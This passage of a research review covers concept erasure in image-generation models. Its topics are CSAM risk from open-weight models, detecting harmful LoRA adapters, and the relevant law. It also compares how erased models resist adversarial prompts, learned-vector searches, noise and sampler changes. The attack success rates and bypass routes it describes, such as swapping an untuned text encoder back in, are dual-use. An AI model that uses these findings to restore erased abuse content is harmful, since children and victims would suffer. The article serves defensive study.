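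This argument is weaker when a developer erases the concept before the first release and keeps the original model private. No older copy is then in circulation, so the erasure's effectiveness depends on how easily someone can restore the concept by fine-tuning. Even then, someone who wants images of the concept may be able to generate them with another open model.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stability AI and its partners published the first Stable Diffusion weights in August 2022. Runway, one of those partners, put version 1.5 on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that October. Version 2, which was trained on filtered data, followed in November. Runway deleted its official copy of version 1.5 in August 2024, but by then the model had been public for almost two years and other people had copies they could repost.

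People still use Stable Diffusion 1.5. For *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) collected 63,288 LoRA adapters from one large hosting platform. Among those with a known base model, 4.0%, or about 2,500, were for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Versions 2 and 3 together accounted for only 2.0%.

Some of the adapters for version 1.5 probably date from before Runway's deletion, so they are not evidence of new activity. Users also had reasons to avoid version 2 that were unrelated to its filter, such as its different text encoder. But version 1.5 is clearly still easy to get. Africa and colleagues trained 957 new adapters for it, and several erasure studies from 2025 and 2026 start from version 1.4 or 1.5.

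Most hobbyists have moved on, though mainly to other open models. FLUX accounted for 68.7% of the adapters and SDXL for 18.5%.

### What the abuse figures count

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organization that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to have it removed, assessed 6,310 AI-generated images as illegal in the first half of 2026 (bdnews24, *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026*, 2026). That is 40% more than the 4,512 it found in all of 2025 (Pandey, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, 2026). If it finds as many in the second half of 2026, the annual total will have nearly tripled.

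Analysts checked these images, so the count is good evidence that the material exists and that they are finding more of it. The count is not an estimate of how much exists, and part of the rise could come from more searching or better detection. It also excludes videos and anything that offenders keep on their own computers. The published figures do not break the images down by model, so they cannot show how many were made with open-weight models.

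The most widely quoted American figure needs more care. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, which takes reports of suspected child exploitation from companies and the public. It received 1.5 million reports connected with generative AI in 2025, up from 67,000 in 2024. MIT's press release on an auditing method, carried in WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, described all 1.5 million as reports of AI-generated CSAM. The breakdown in NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* is very different:

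| Subject of the reports | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's reports, with no actionable information | 1.1 million |
| Users working on a CSAM file with AI tools, with no text prompt included | more than 145,000 |
| A link to AI, but too little information to tell what it was | more than 133,000 |
| Users trying to generate CSAM from an uploaded file and a text prompt | more than 30,000 |
| CSAM that companies found in training data | more than 12,000 |
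| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | more than 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | more than 3,000 |

Amazon's reports were about pictures and videos from the public web that it had scanned before training its own models. After human review, Amazon confirmed 4,376 reports as CSAM and retracted the other 1,093,671 (99.60%) as false positives. The retracted reports made up nearly three-quarters of the 1.5 million.

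NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives a better figure, more than 182,000 reports of people possessing, generating or trying to generate AI-made CSAM. This figure appears to combine three rows of the table, the largest of which covers people altering existing abuse files. Altering these files is a serious crime and causes new harm to real victims, but it differs from producing an image from a text prompt.

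Even the smaller figure is weak evidence about open models, because companies submit about 99% of all CyberTipline reports and can only report what they see on their own services. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home may never appear in the data. Rebecca Portnoff of Thorn told Bloomberg that there is "almost no way to have oversight" of a model running on a private system (Tangermann, 2026, *A Core Demographic of People Who Love AI*). By her count, offenders now use more than 500 open models, up from fewer than a dozen two years earlier. This is probably the most direct evidence that open distribution matters, though the count comes from one expert and does not show how much material each model produced.

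A class action in the United States concerns both hosted and open models. The plaintiffs allege that people used AI tools from SpaceXAI and Stability AI to make sexually explicit images of them as children, and new plaintiffs had joined by July 2026, according to *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (Huo, 2026). The allegations have not been proven in court. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, runs the chatbot Grok as a hosted service, while Stability AI is best known for its open models.

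### What a hosting site can do

Few people train an image model from scratch. Most get one from a site such as Hugging Face or Civitai, along with adapters made by other users, and those sites can decide what to host. They can delete a model, screen adapters when users upload them, and run classifiers on the sample pictures that uploaders display. If a site also generates images for its users, it can check those too.

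At present, the sites depend heavily on reports from others to find harmful models. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, explain that Civitai uses a form of concept erasure in its online generator to prevent CSAM, but relies on users and outside organizations to notify it of harmful models. The erasure does not affect an adapter that someone downloads and runs elsewhere.

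An uploader's description is not much help, since an offender has reason to write a misleading one. Adapter files can also contain a record of how they were trained, but only 21% of those in Africa and colleagues' collection came from software that keeps a detailed record. Another 45% came from a program that records little more than the base model, the length of training and one trigger word.

Testers usually find out what a model can do by prompting it and looking at the images. Suriyakumar and colleagues point out that doing this for CSAM would be a crime in the United States, whatever the tester's intentions. A site therefore needs a way to judge an adapter without generating images, and two studies from 2026 offer one.

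### Testing an adapter with random noise

Suriyakumar and colleagues, a team from MIT, Boston University and Thorn, call their method Gaussian probing. It works like this:

1. The program adds the adapter to its base model and feeds in pure random noise, with no prompt.
2. The model runs through its denoising steps while the program records the activity in chosen layers.
3. The program averages that activity over all the steps, then over many different samples of noise.
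4. A simple classifier compares the average with those from adapters whose purpose is already known.

The program never converts the latent into a picture, so there is nothing to look at. For an adapter Δ, the average is

Φ(Δ) = (1/m) Σⱼ (1/T) Σₜ H⁽ᵗ⁾(Δ; νⱼ)

where ν₁ to ν_m are the noise samples, T is the number of steps and H⁽ᵗ⁾ is the recorded activity at step t. The method rests on the idea that an adapter trained on one kind of picture pulls the model towards that kind of picture, even when it starts from noise and has no instructions.

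A simpler test would look at the adapter's weights directly, and the team compared the two approaches on adapters from Civitai. The ones for adult content tended to be larger, with a median rank (the width of the thin matrices B and A) of 64, against 32 for the others. A classifier can rely on that difference without learning anything about content, and an uploader could then disguise an adapter by changing its scale.

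To test this, the team gave every adapter's changes the same overall size. They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random harmful adapter above a random harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC of the classifier that used the weights directly fell from 0.920 to 0.832, while that of Gaussian probing rose from 0.924 to 0.943.

For the main test, organizations with legal authority to hold CSAM adapters let the team run the method on 126 of them without taking possession of them. Of these, 18 were for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for SDXL and 74 for FLUX. The team mixed them with about 1,000 ordinary and adult adapters from Civitai, and the method identified all 126.

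The "100 percent accuracy" in MIT's July 2026 announcement means that the method missed none of the harmful adapters, but it also wrongly flagged some ordinary ones. It flagged 4.21% of the ordinary adapters for FLUX and less than 1% for each of the other two models. The higher rate for FLUX may be partly because the team used only four noise samples per adapter, compared with 512 for the others.

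A method can score perfectly on a small sample and still have a fairly high miss rate. If this one missed 15% of all CSAM adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, it would still catch 18 out of 18 about one time in twenty. By the same reasoning, the miss rate for all 126 adapters together could be as high as 2.3%. Both figures assume that the adapters are a random sample of those in circulation, but the team deliberately withheld how they were found.

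False alarms could be a bigger problem in practice. Suppose users upload 100,000 adapters to a site, and 100 of them are for CSAM. At the FLUX error rate, the method would flag all 100, along with about 4,200 harmless ones. Staff could not check doubtful cases by generating pictures, so the site would have to delete many innocent uploads or find another way to review them. A few of the adult adapters that the method flagged may have been trained partly on CSAM, in which case it was right to flag them.

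The method looks for adapters trained directly on abuse material. Suriyakumar and colleagues list harmful abilities that come from combining several adapters or merging models as outside its scope, although such combinations make filtering difficult. They also did not test whole models, even though an unaltered base model may already be able to produce such images, and they tried only one form of disguise.

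### Reading the adapter's weights

Africa and colleagues use only the adapter's weights and never run the model at all. In the simplest case, the adapter's correction to a weight matrix is

BA = γ w aᵀ

Here, a is the cue that activates the adapter, w is what the adapter adds to the picture, and γ is the adapter's strength. An uploader can easily change the cue or the strength, but changing w would change what the adapter draws.

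For example, let w be (0.6, 0.8), a be (1, 0) and γ be 2. The first column of the correction is then (1.2, 1.6) and the second is all zeros. Doubling the strength makes the first column (2.4, 3.2), which still points in the same direction as w. In a real adapter, where the pattern is less exact, a standard calculation, singular value decomposition, finds this direction. The program does this for each cross-attention layer and passes the results to a simple classifier.

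The team had no access to CSAM adapters, so they used age as a lawful proxy. They trained 300 adapters on AI-generated faces of children, youths or adults, and the classifier distinguished the three groups with an AUROC of 0.993. Gaussian probing scored 0.967 on the same task. When the team applied the age classifier to 627 adapters for unrelated subjects, such as birds and textures, it made no confident mistakes.

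They also trained adapters that showed a particular age group only when the prompt contained a trigger word. The average AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.83, but it was still 0.96 for children. This is useful because an adapter can look harmless in every sample picture if nobody knows the trigger.

However, an adapter that has learned to draw children is usually legal, and someone may have made it to illustrate a picture book. A site would need to detect children and sexual content together, which the study did not test. The classifier was also less confident when children made up a smaller share of the training pictures, and it rated "child" as the more likely label only once that share reached about 55%. Two ways of evading the method (the team withheld the details) were moderately effective, so a clean result does not prove that an adapter is safe.

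Neither study provides much information about offenders who exchange files privately. Police could use the same tests on a seized computer, but a hosting site can screen only what people upload to it.

### What the law covers

British law now covers the models as well as the images. The Crime and Policing Act became law on April 29, 2026, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026). Section 72, *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, makes it an offence to make or adapt something to create child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*.

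It is less clear when the offence takes effect. The official online text, *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, still marked the section "prospective" in August 2026, meaning it was not yet in force. News reports in October described the ban as current law.

The wording appears to fit an adapter trained on abuse material. A general-purpose model such as Stable Diffusion is a harder case, because its developers did not make it for that use, though some people use it that way. The IWF wants a binding law requiring companies to build systems that cannot produce abuse images, which no developer of an open model could promise on the evidence so far.

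The same Act separately criminalizes making or supplying "purported intimate image generators", which are tools that produce fake intimate pictures. The Home Office gave police guidance on this offence in October 2026 (*Making or supplying purported intimate image generators*). In November 2025, the British government also announced plans to let authorized developers and child-protection groups test whether models can produce CSAM, which they could not otherwise do without risking prosecution.

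A 2011 European Union directive treats realistic images of child abuse as illegal even if no real child was involved. It predates modern image generators and has no specific rule about models. It also lets member states exempt some wholly artificial images that a person makes and keeps for private use, which is a problem now that anyone can run a generator at home. The European Commission proposed an update in 2024, and the IWF was still urging the EU to act when it released its figures for the first half of 2026.

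In the United States, the ban on generating CSAM limits how researchers can improve their tests. Suriyakumar and colleagues avoided fine-tuning their noise samples to improve detection, because the tuned samples might have produced CSAM and the attempt could have counted as intent. Federal law also requires companies to report suspected CSAM to NCMEC once they become aware of it. That helps with images on a company's own servers, but a developer does not see what people do with a downloaded model.

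### The case for open release

Restricting open models would affect many people who do nothing wrong. With open weights, an artist can adapt a model to an unusual style, work without sending private pictures to a company, and keep using the model if the company closes. Researchers also need open weights. Most of the erasure methods described so far exist because their inventors could download and modify Stable Diffusion, and outsiders could check the results the same way.

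Suriyakumar and colleagues warn that automated filtering could drift into censorship without clear policies and human oversight, because someone has to decide which abilities are unacceptable. That decision is easy for CSAM but much harder for nudity, which appears in a lot of legitimate art.

Keeping new models closed can still limit what offenders have, even if they already have Stable Diffusion 1.5. In the MIT and Thorn test, 74 of the 126 CSAM adapters were for FLUX, which came out in 2024. The sample may not be typical, but it shows that offenders adopt newer models, so each new open release can give them something they did not have. Supporters of open release can also argue that restrictions now come too late, because closing a new model doesn't take away the old ones. That argument would be strong if offenders were content with the old models.

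The operator of a closed service can check prompts and pictures, ban a user, report a crime and replace the model for everyone at once. None of this is possible with a downloaded copy. Even Stella Biderman, who leads the open-source research group EleutherAI and generally favours open release, regards CSAM as the one clear case in which closed models are safer. Still, being closed does not by itself make a service safe, as the allegations about Grok suggest.

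That exception is hard to apply to a general-purpose model. Adult nudity and violent scenes are lawful in many of the countries where these models circulate, and most people who download one want it for something else. A developer cannot publish the weights for those people and withhold them from offenders, so it has to release them to everyone or to no one, unless it can make an open model that stays unable to produce CSAM after people alter it.

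## Do erased models resist adversarial prompts?

People can try to get unwanted content from an erased model through prompts, without altering the model. A tester can ask for the content outright, use innocent-sounding wording that happens to produce it, or use adversarial prompts.

Unsafe pictures often come from innocent-sounding prompts. Chen and colleagues tested 404 prompts from Lexica, a public archive of users' prompts. An automatic scorer rated about 1% of the prompts as clearly offensive, but human judges found 54% of the resulting pictures unsafe.

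Some adversarial prompts need only black-box access. In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the tuned model's weights to search for prompts that make it generate the erased content.

### Thirteen methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4

In one of the broadest comparisons of erasure methods for unsafe content, Chen and colleagues applied 13 methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested each on four sets of prompts. The prompts in I2P and the Lexica set are mostly mildly worded, while those in the 4chan set are offensive. The prompts in Template, the smallest set, request unsafe content directly by putting 30 explicit phrases into a fixed sentence. They generated 8,015 images with each method and used a vision-language model to check each image for nudity, violence or horror.

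In this test, each method had to erase 14 keywords at once, covering nudity, violence and horror. For the adversarial test that followed, the team used a separate version of each method for each theme. They made 501 adversarial prompts with Ring-A-Bell, a black-box method, and generated ten pictures from each prompt.

The table gives erasure proportions. The methods in the first four rows guide the model at inference time, and the others change the weights. SPM is a small add-on that acts only when a prompt is close in meaning to the erased concept. Self-Discovery learns a safe counterpart to the concept from harmless images.

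| Method | Four ordinary sets, 14 keywords at once | Adversarial set, one theme at a time | I2P, nudity version | Adversarial set, nudity version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative prompt | 72% | 34% | 83% | 6% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | 58% | 32% | 67% | 3% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong | 80% | 74% | 91% | 51% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum | 92% | 96% | 97% | 94% |
| ESD-u | 5% | 24% | 64% | 44% |
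| ESD-x | 8% | 15% | 42% | 11% |
| SPM | 6% | 6% | 8% | 1% |
| UCE | 26% | 46% | 65% | 49% |
| Concept ablation | 29% | 22% | 47% | 4% |
| Self-Discovery | 56% | 11% | 73% | 10% |
| SalUn | 64% | 56% | 81% | 74% |
| MACE | 34% | 85% | 65% | 92% |
| AdvUnlearn | 71% | 94% | 72% | 92% |

The 14-keyword results are not comparable with the adversarial results for all themes. MACE did better in the adversarial test because it had only a single theme to erase, not 14 keywords. ESD-u cut unsafe pictures from I2P by only 6% when erasing all 14 keywords, but the version tuned for nudity alone cut nudity by 64%. Chen and colleagues think this is because methods like ESD depend on settings that suit one concept at a time. The 5% in the table is therefore a poor guide to how well ESD erases nudity.

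The two nudity columns are a fairer comparison because they use the same tuned models. Most methods did worse on the adversarial prompts, and some nearly stopped working. The negative prompt fell from 83% to 6%, Self-Discovery from 73% to 10% and concept ablation from 47% to 4%. UCE and SalUn lost less.

AdvUnlearn and MACE did better on the adversarial prompts than on I2P. One likely reason is that Ring-A-Bell's prompts express nudity strongly, so a tuned model can detect it more easily, whereas nudity on I2P often results from prompts worded about something else. Chen and colleagues also suggest that MACE depends less on wording because it learns from unsafe images as well as text.

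Horror was harder to erase than nudity or violence. On the adversarial prompts, AdvUnlearn cut violence by 99.7% but horror by 84%, and MACE cut violence by 92% but horror by 60%. On ordinary I2P prompts, AdvUnlearn cut horror by only 45%. Horror depends on mood and setting as much as on any particular object, so a list of keywords covers it poorly.

Seven of the nine methods that change the weights had their best result on the explicit Template prompts. With all 14 keywords, MACE cut unsafe pictures by 67% on that set, compared with 33% on I2P and 10% on 4chan. This suggests weight changes work better against direct requests than indirect ones, though 30 prompts is a small sample.

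Adding keywords did not reliably help. Using four keywords for nudity instead of one improved UCE's result on I2P from 49% to 65% but lowered AdvUnlearn's from 82% to 72%.

The team also tested Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose developers had filtered its training data. It produced only 2% fewer unsafe pictures than version 1.4 across the four ordinary sets, and 14% more on the explicit prompts.

The strongest form of Safe Latent Diffusion had the best overall result in both tests. It is therefore a good choice for a hosted service whose operator can accept its effect on other pictures, but not for an open model. Among the methods that change the weights, AdvUnlearn came first in both tests.

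### Training against an attacker

Ordinary erasure trains a model on the concept's name or a fixed list of descriptions. Adversarial training also searches for inputs that still bring the concept back and trains the model on those. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, the paper that introduced AdvUnlearn, treats this as a problem with two levels. The outer level chooses the weights θ that minimize

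L_erase(θ, c*) + γ · L_keep(θ)

The inner level supplies c*, the input that brings the tuned model closest to drawing the erased concept. L_erase is small when the model no longer draws the concept from that input, and AdvUnlearn uses ESD's target for it. L_keep is the retention term, which protects ordinary pictures:

L_keep(θ) = average of ‖ε_θ(x_t, k) − ε_original(x_t, k)‖²

Here k is a harmless prompt, and the two noise predictions come from the tuned model and the original. The retention term has weight γ.

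Suppose the concept's name now produces the concept 5% of the time, while two odd phrasings produce it 60% and 30% of the time. Ordinary erasure keeps training on the name, where little is left to fix. The inner search finds the 60% phrasing, and the outer update might reduce its rate to 10%. The next search finds the 30% phrasing. This repeats as long as the search finds weak points, so an input it always misses may keep working.

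*Defensive Unlearning* measured each part of the method with UnlearnDiffAtk, a white-box attack that starts from 142 I2P prompts for nudity.

| Version | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Original model | 100% |
| ESD | 73% |
| ESD with adversarial training, no retention term | 43% |
| Adversarial training and retention term, tuning the U-Net | 65% |
| Adversarial training and retention term, tuning the text encoder (AdvUnlearn) | 21% |
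| AdvUnlearn with a faster, one-step inner search | 29% |

Adversarial training alone greatly reduced the attack success rate but visibly damaged ordinary pictures. Adding the retention term repaired most of that damage but removed much of the protection. Training the text encoder instead of the U-Net gave a much better balance between protection and image quality, probably because every written prompt passes through the encoder.

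Attack success also depends on the choice of harmless prompts. If some of them tend to produce nudity, the retention term preserves what the other term is meant to erase. Using a language model to remove such prompts from the list lowered the attack success rate from 38% to 21%.

The search found a working prompt from 30 of the 142 starting points, a 21% success rate. If each starting point were an independent try, an attacker would need 13 searches for a 95% chance of at least one success. The attacker could then reuse a working prompt or share it with others who have the same model.

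AdvUnlearn did better on other concepts. The attack succeeded against it 2% of the time for Van Gogh's style and 4% to 14% of the time for four kinds of object. Against ESD, the attack succeeded 36% of the time for Van Gogh's style and 26% to 60% of the time for the objects.

A tuned text encoder can also protect other models that use the same kind of encoder. Putting AdvUnlearn's encoder into Stable Diffusion 1.5 cut the attack success rate from 96% to 16%. The rate fell less in two models with more distinct styles, from 83% to 43% in Protogen and from 90% to 61% in DreamShaper. So a developer cannot assume that an encoder that works well in one model will protect a customized version equally well. Because encoders are interchangeable, someone running the model on a home computer can also remove the protection by putting an untuned encoder back.

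### RACE, STEREO and a cheaper search

The inner search takes most of AdvUnlearn's training time. An input may revive the concept from one sample of random noise and not from another, so estimating how reliably it does so takes many samples. Yin, Tian and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) that existing methods save time by using too few. AdvUnlearn draws one new sample at each step of the search, while RACE, from *R.A.C.E* (2024), uses the same sample throughout.

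Yin and colleagues ran several versions of the search for adversarial inputs on partly erased models. Searches with fewer samples found inputs whose pictures looked less like the erased concept. Training a model to resist these inputs would leave it vulnerable to ones that reproduce the concept more closely.

Their own method, S-GRACE, also uses a single sample but keeps the search close in meaning to the erased concept. A white-box attack succeeded 13% of the time with this guidance and 74% without it. S-GRACE took 4 minutes to train on their hardware, compared with 72 minutes for RACE and 19.5 hours for AdvUnlearn.

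STEREO first searches for learned vectors, which the model can take directly as input in place of written words, and then trains the model to resist them.

The next table gives the team's attack success rates for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They took some figures from the methods' own papers and measured the rest.

| Method | Ordinary prompts | Black-box adversarial prompts | White-box search for text | White-box search for a learned vector |
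|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14% | 26% | 80% | not reported |
| AdvUnlearn | 8% | 17% | 21% | 58% |
| RACE | 5% | 20% | 47% | 71% |
| STEREO | 4% | 8% | 31% | 6% |
| S-GRACE | 2% | 6% | 13% | 60% |

RACE looks slightly better than AdvUnlearn on ordinary prompts, but the white-box text search succeeded more than twice as often against RACE. All four adversarially trained methods resisted that search much better than ESD did. Only STEREO resisted learned vectors well.

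STEREO's 6% should be read with some caution because the test used the same kind of attack that STEREO trains against. The text search, which it does not train against, still succeeded 31% of the time. *SuMa* (2025) also found that STEREO resisted learned vectors and RACE did not, but it reports that STEREO reduced image quality. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) reports that STEREO lowered accuracy on unrelated concepts to about 52%.

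All the attacks in the table date from 2023, before AdvUnlearn, RACE and STEREO. The white-box searches adapt to each tuned model, but their designers were trying to defeat ordinary erasure. The table therefore includes no attack designed to exploit the weak points of adversarial training. Such an attack would probably succeed more often, since one of the 2023 attacks already gets past AdvUnlearn and RACE more than half the time.

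Defenses against adversarial prompts have improved unevenly. *AEGIS* (2026) still describes erasing a concept robustly without harming others as an unsolved problem. Its method lowered attack success by about 5% for nudity and 24% for Van Gogh's style.

Violence is even harder to keep erased when the attacker has the weights. In Yin and colleagues' tests, the white-box text search brought violence back 79% of the time under ESD, 68% under RACE and 38% under S-GRACE. For illegal activity, the rates were 85%, 80% and 73%. The inner search seems partly responsible, because the inputs it found for these two concepts produced pictures that had drifted away from those concepts. Chen and colleagues measured 99.7% erasure of violence for AdvUnlearn, which is compatible with these results because they used black-box prompts and a different classifier, and Yin and colleagues did not test AdvUnlearn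 on violence.

### Erasure in the text encoder

Like AdvUnlearn and S-GRACE, a newer method, *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026), tunes the text encoder, but it does not search for attacks. It pairs prompts for nudity with prompts for similar scenes without it. It trains a second network, called a discriminator, to identify which kind of prompt an encoded word came from, while tuning the encoder so that the discriminator cannot do so. Training takes about five seconds.

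A simple bound explains why this should work:

R_concept ≤ R_safe + d/2

R_concept is the chance that a nudity prompt produces nudity, and R_safe is the chance that a safe prompt does. The term d/2 is the largest gap, across a chosen family of classifiers, between how often a classifier flags nudity prompts and how often it flags safe ones. If safe prompts produce nudity 1% of the time and this gap is 10 percentage points, nudity prompts produce nudity at most 11% of the time.

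The bound describes an average over a particular collection of prompts. An attacker can pick an unusual prompt from outside it, so the bound does not guarantee that an attack will fail, and the evidence for TEA's robustness has to come from tests.

Aligning only the words that express a forbidden concept is not enough, because the text encoder spreads information about one word into the vectors for the others. MACE's first step addresses the same problem. When Farashah and colleagues aligned only the words that expressed nudity, prompts from MMA-Diffusion, a black-box set, succeeded 28% of the time. When they aligned every word, the rate was 1.2%.

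Across three sets of black-box adversarial prompts, attacks succeeded an average of 1.1% of the time against TEA, 1.4% against AdvUnlearn and 33% against ESD. A model that resists black-box attacks can still be vulnerable to an attacker who has its weights. GLoCE, which adds small switchable modules to the denoising network, had an average black-box attack success rate of 3.1%, but in a white-box test the attacker succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 4% against TEA.

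### Why the same attack gets different scores

Attack success rates vary a lot between studies, even when the attack and the erasure method have the same names. Ring-A-Bell prompts brought nudity back in models erased with ESD 14% of the time in tests by Kusumba and colleagues, 26% in tests by Yin and colleagues and by Farashah and colleagues, and 46% in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*.

Part of the difference comes from the prompts. Kusumba and colleagues' prompts worked on the original model only 59.5% of the time, whereas those in the other two comparisons worked almost every time. Dividing ESD's rate by the original model's gives 23%, 26% and 27%, which removes most of the gap between the three studies.

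The detector's settings also affect the results. Yin and colleagues report 17% for AdvUnlearn under Ring-A-Bell, while Farashah and colleagues report 0.9%. Both used NudeNet, but Yin and colleagues counted any body part detected at a confidence of 0.45, while Farashah and colleagues required 0.6 for this set. The stricter requirement would miss some borderline pictures, but the gap is so large that the two sets of prompts probably differed too.

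A prompt that fails with one sample of starting noise may work with another. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* trains erasure methods on noise samples chosen to expose failures. This lowered the Ring-A-Bell rate from 46% to 36% for ESD, from 53% to 32% for EAP, and from 1.4% to 0.4% for Receler, which already includes adversarial training. Even with the added training, ESD remained far less resistant than methods that train against adversarial inputs.

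### From Stable Diffusion 1.4 to newer models

Yin and colleagues also tuned SDXL, a larger model from 2023, but tested it only on ordinary I2P prompts. Nudity appeared in 11.3% of the original model's pictures, 10.3% after ESD and 5.4% after S-GRACE. Yin and colleagues left SDXL's second encoder unchanged, and much of the text passes through it, so tuning both encoders might work better.

Farashah and colleagues provide a more useful comparison because they tested three methods on both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 3.5. SAFREE is a form of guidance, and DES and TEA tune the text encoder. The table gives the average success rate over the three black-box sets.

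| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.6% | 42.8% |
| SAFREE | 55.6% | 25.1% |
| DES | 1.2% | 24.9% |
| TEA | 1.1% | 7.5% |

The published prompts worked less than half as often on version 3.5, even before any erasure. People had made them for older models, so this is weak evidence that version 3.5 is safer. Prompts made for version 3.5 might work much more often.

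Relative to each original model, SAFREE cut average attack success by 40% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 41% on 3.5. DES and TEA both cut it by 99% on 1.4, but on 3.5 DES cut it by 42% and TEA by 82%, so DES let through more than three times as many attacks as TEA. A method's score on an old model is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on a new one.

One reason may be that Stable Diffusion 3.5 processes a prompt with several text encoders, including T5, a language model in which every word can draw on every other, whereas CLIP's encoder passes information only from earlier words to later ones. A method has to remove the concept from every encoder, or the image network can still get it from one the method missed.

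Farashah and colleagues also moved their tuned encoders from Stable Diffusion 3.5 to FLUX.1-dev without further training, and the success rate fell on all three prompt sets, which is encouraging for developers who want to protect several models at once. But the tests on these newer models reused existing prompts, and the paper claims resistance to white-box attacks only for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Because anyone can download the weights of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, a more relevant test would be to search for new adversarial prompts against the tuned models.

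## Is the concept removed or only suppressed?

When no prompt produces the concept, the model may have lost it, or it may still be able to draw it but no longer connect it with words. AdvUnlearn's results hint at the second explanation, since learned vectors brought nudity back far more often than written prompts did.

Researchers have begun to test models with erased concepts using more than text prompts, for example by giving them half-finished images or changing their internal activations.

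### Avoidance and destruction

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025; not the Lu behind MACE) describe two things an edit might do to a model in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* In *guidance-based avoidance*, the edit interferes with how the prompt steers the picture. The word "church" no longer leads to a church, but the model still assigns a reasonable likelihood to images of churches. In *destruction-based removal*, the edit lowers that likelihood, possibly to zero, even without a prompt.

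Bayes' rule shows where each one acts:

P(x|c) ∝ P(x) · P(c|x)

P(x) is how likely the model is to generate picture x from a blank prompt, and P(c|x) is how well that picture fits the prompt c. Avoidance disrupts P(c|x), while destruction lowers P(x) for every picture of the concept.

Suppose a model with a blank prompt draws a church about once in 1,000 pictures, and the word "church" multiplies the odds by 100,000. The odds are then about 100 to 1, so nearly every picture shows a church. Avoidance might cut the word's multiplier to 1, so the prompt "church" would produce only one church in 1,000 pictures. But a half-finished picture of a steeple could multiply the odds by 100,000 on its own and bring the churches back. Destruction might instead cut the starting chance to one in a billion. Even if the word or the steeple multiplied the odds by 100,000, the model would then draw only one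 church in 10,000 pictures.

ESD could result in either destruction or avoidance of the concept. Its formula lowers the probability of any picture that shows the concept, which is destruction. However, its training targets only the predictions the model makes when given the concept's name, so the result could easily be avoidance.

The two mechanisms should lead to different behaviour. A model that avoids a concept should draw it again when cued by something other than its name, and should draw related concepts almost as well as before. Given the concept's name, it should produce a variety of unrelated pictures, much as it would for a meaningless prompt. A model that has lost the concept should fail to draw it whatever the cue. Its guidance still works, so the name should push it towards the nearest thing it can draw, and it should produce much the same substitute each time. Its drawings of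 related concepts are likely to suffer more.

### Seven erasure methods under test

Lu and colleagues erased ten kinds of object and three artists' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven methods. Four of these were ESD-x, ESD-u, UCE and STEREO. RECE makes UCE-like edits repeatedly, each time looking for word vectors that still bring the concept back. Gradient ascent trains the model to get worse at the concept. The task vector method first trains a copy to get better at it, then moves the original weights the opposite way:

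θ_new = θ − λ(θ_copy − θ)

where θ is the original weights, θ_copy is the weights of the trained copy, and λ sets the strength.

One kind of probe gives the erased model visual context. In the *completion* version, the original model starts a picture and the erased model finishes it. In the *inpainting* version, the erased model fills in a missing part of a picture of the concept. Another probe uses the ordinary prompt but adds extra random noise after each denoising step, so the picture can develop differently than it usually would. The team also searched for learned vectors, as earlier studies had done.

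The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier recognized the erased concept.

| Method | Concept's name | Learned vector | Completion after 5 of 50 steps | Completion after 10 of 50 steps | Added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 21.9% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 30.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 27.7% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 13.0% |
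| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 11.0% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 1.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.7% |

Searching for a learned vector requires the erased model's weights, and completion also requires the original model. Adding noise requires only control of the program that runs the model, which anyone with a downloaded copy has.

All seven methods do well in the "concept's name" column. In the other columns, UCE, both forms of ESD and RECE behave much as expected from avoidance, while gradient ascent comes closest to destruction. RECE's results also show that testing with text alone can be misleading. UnlearnDiffAtk, the white-box search for adversarial prompts, succeeded against RECE only 7.2% of the time, compared with 26.8% for UCE, but RECE's model completed more than a third of the pictures that the original model had barely begun.

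The noise results are lower than some of the others, but they are probably the best evidence of suppression, because random noise contains no information about churches or Van Gogh. However, the team gave each model several attempts and kept the picture that best matched the concept, so the rates are not for a single try.

A user could bring back an erased object without meaning to, just by changing the sampler (the rule for getting from one denoising step to the next). Many tests of erasure use a sampler that adds no randomness after the starting noise, and with it, models tuned with ESD and UCE drew the erased concepts close to 0% of the time. With another standard sampler that adds a moderate amount of noise, the classifier recognized the concept in 13% of pictures for ESD-u, 17% for UCE and 20% for ESD-x.

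The inpainting results are harder to interpret. The classifier recognized the concept in 62% to 69% of the filled-in pictures, depending on the method, and in 78% for the original model. These high rates may not mean that the methods failed, because the classifier also saw the uncovered parts of each picture, and a church with its middle missing is still fairly easy to recognize.

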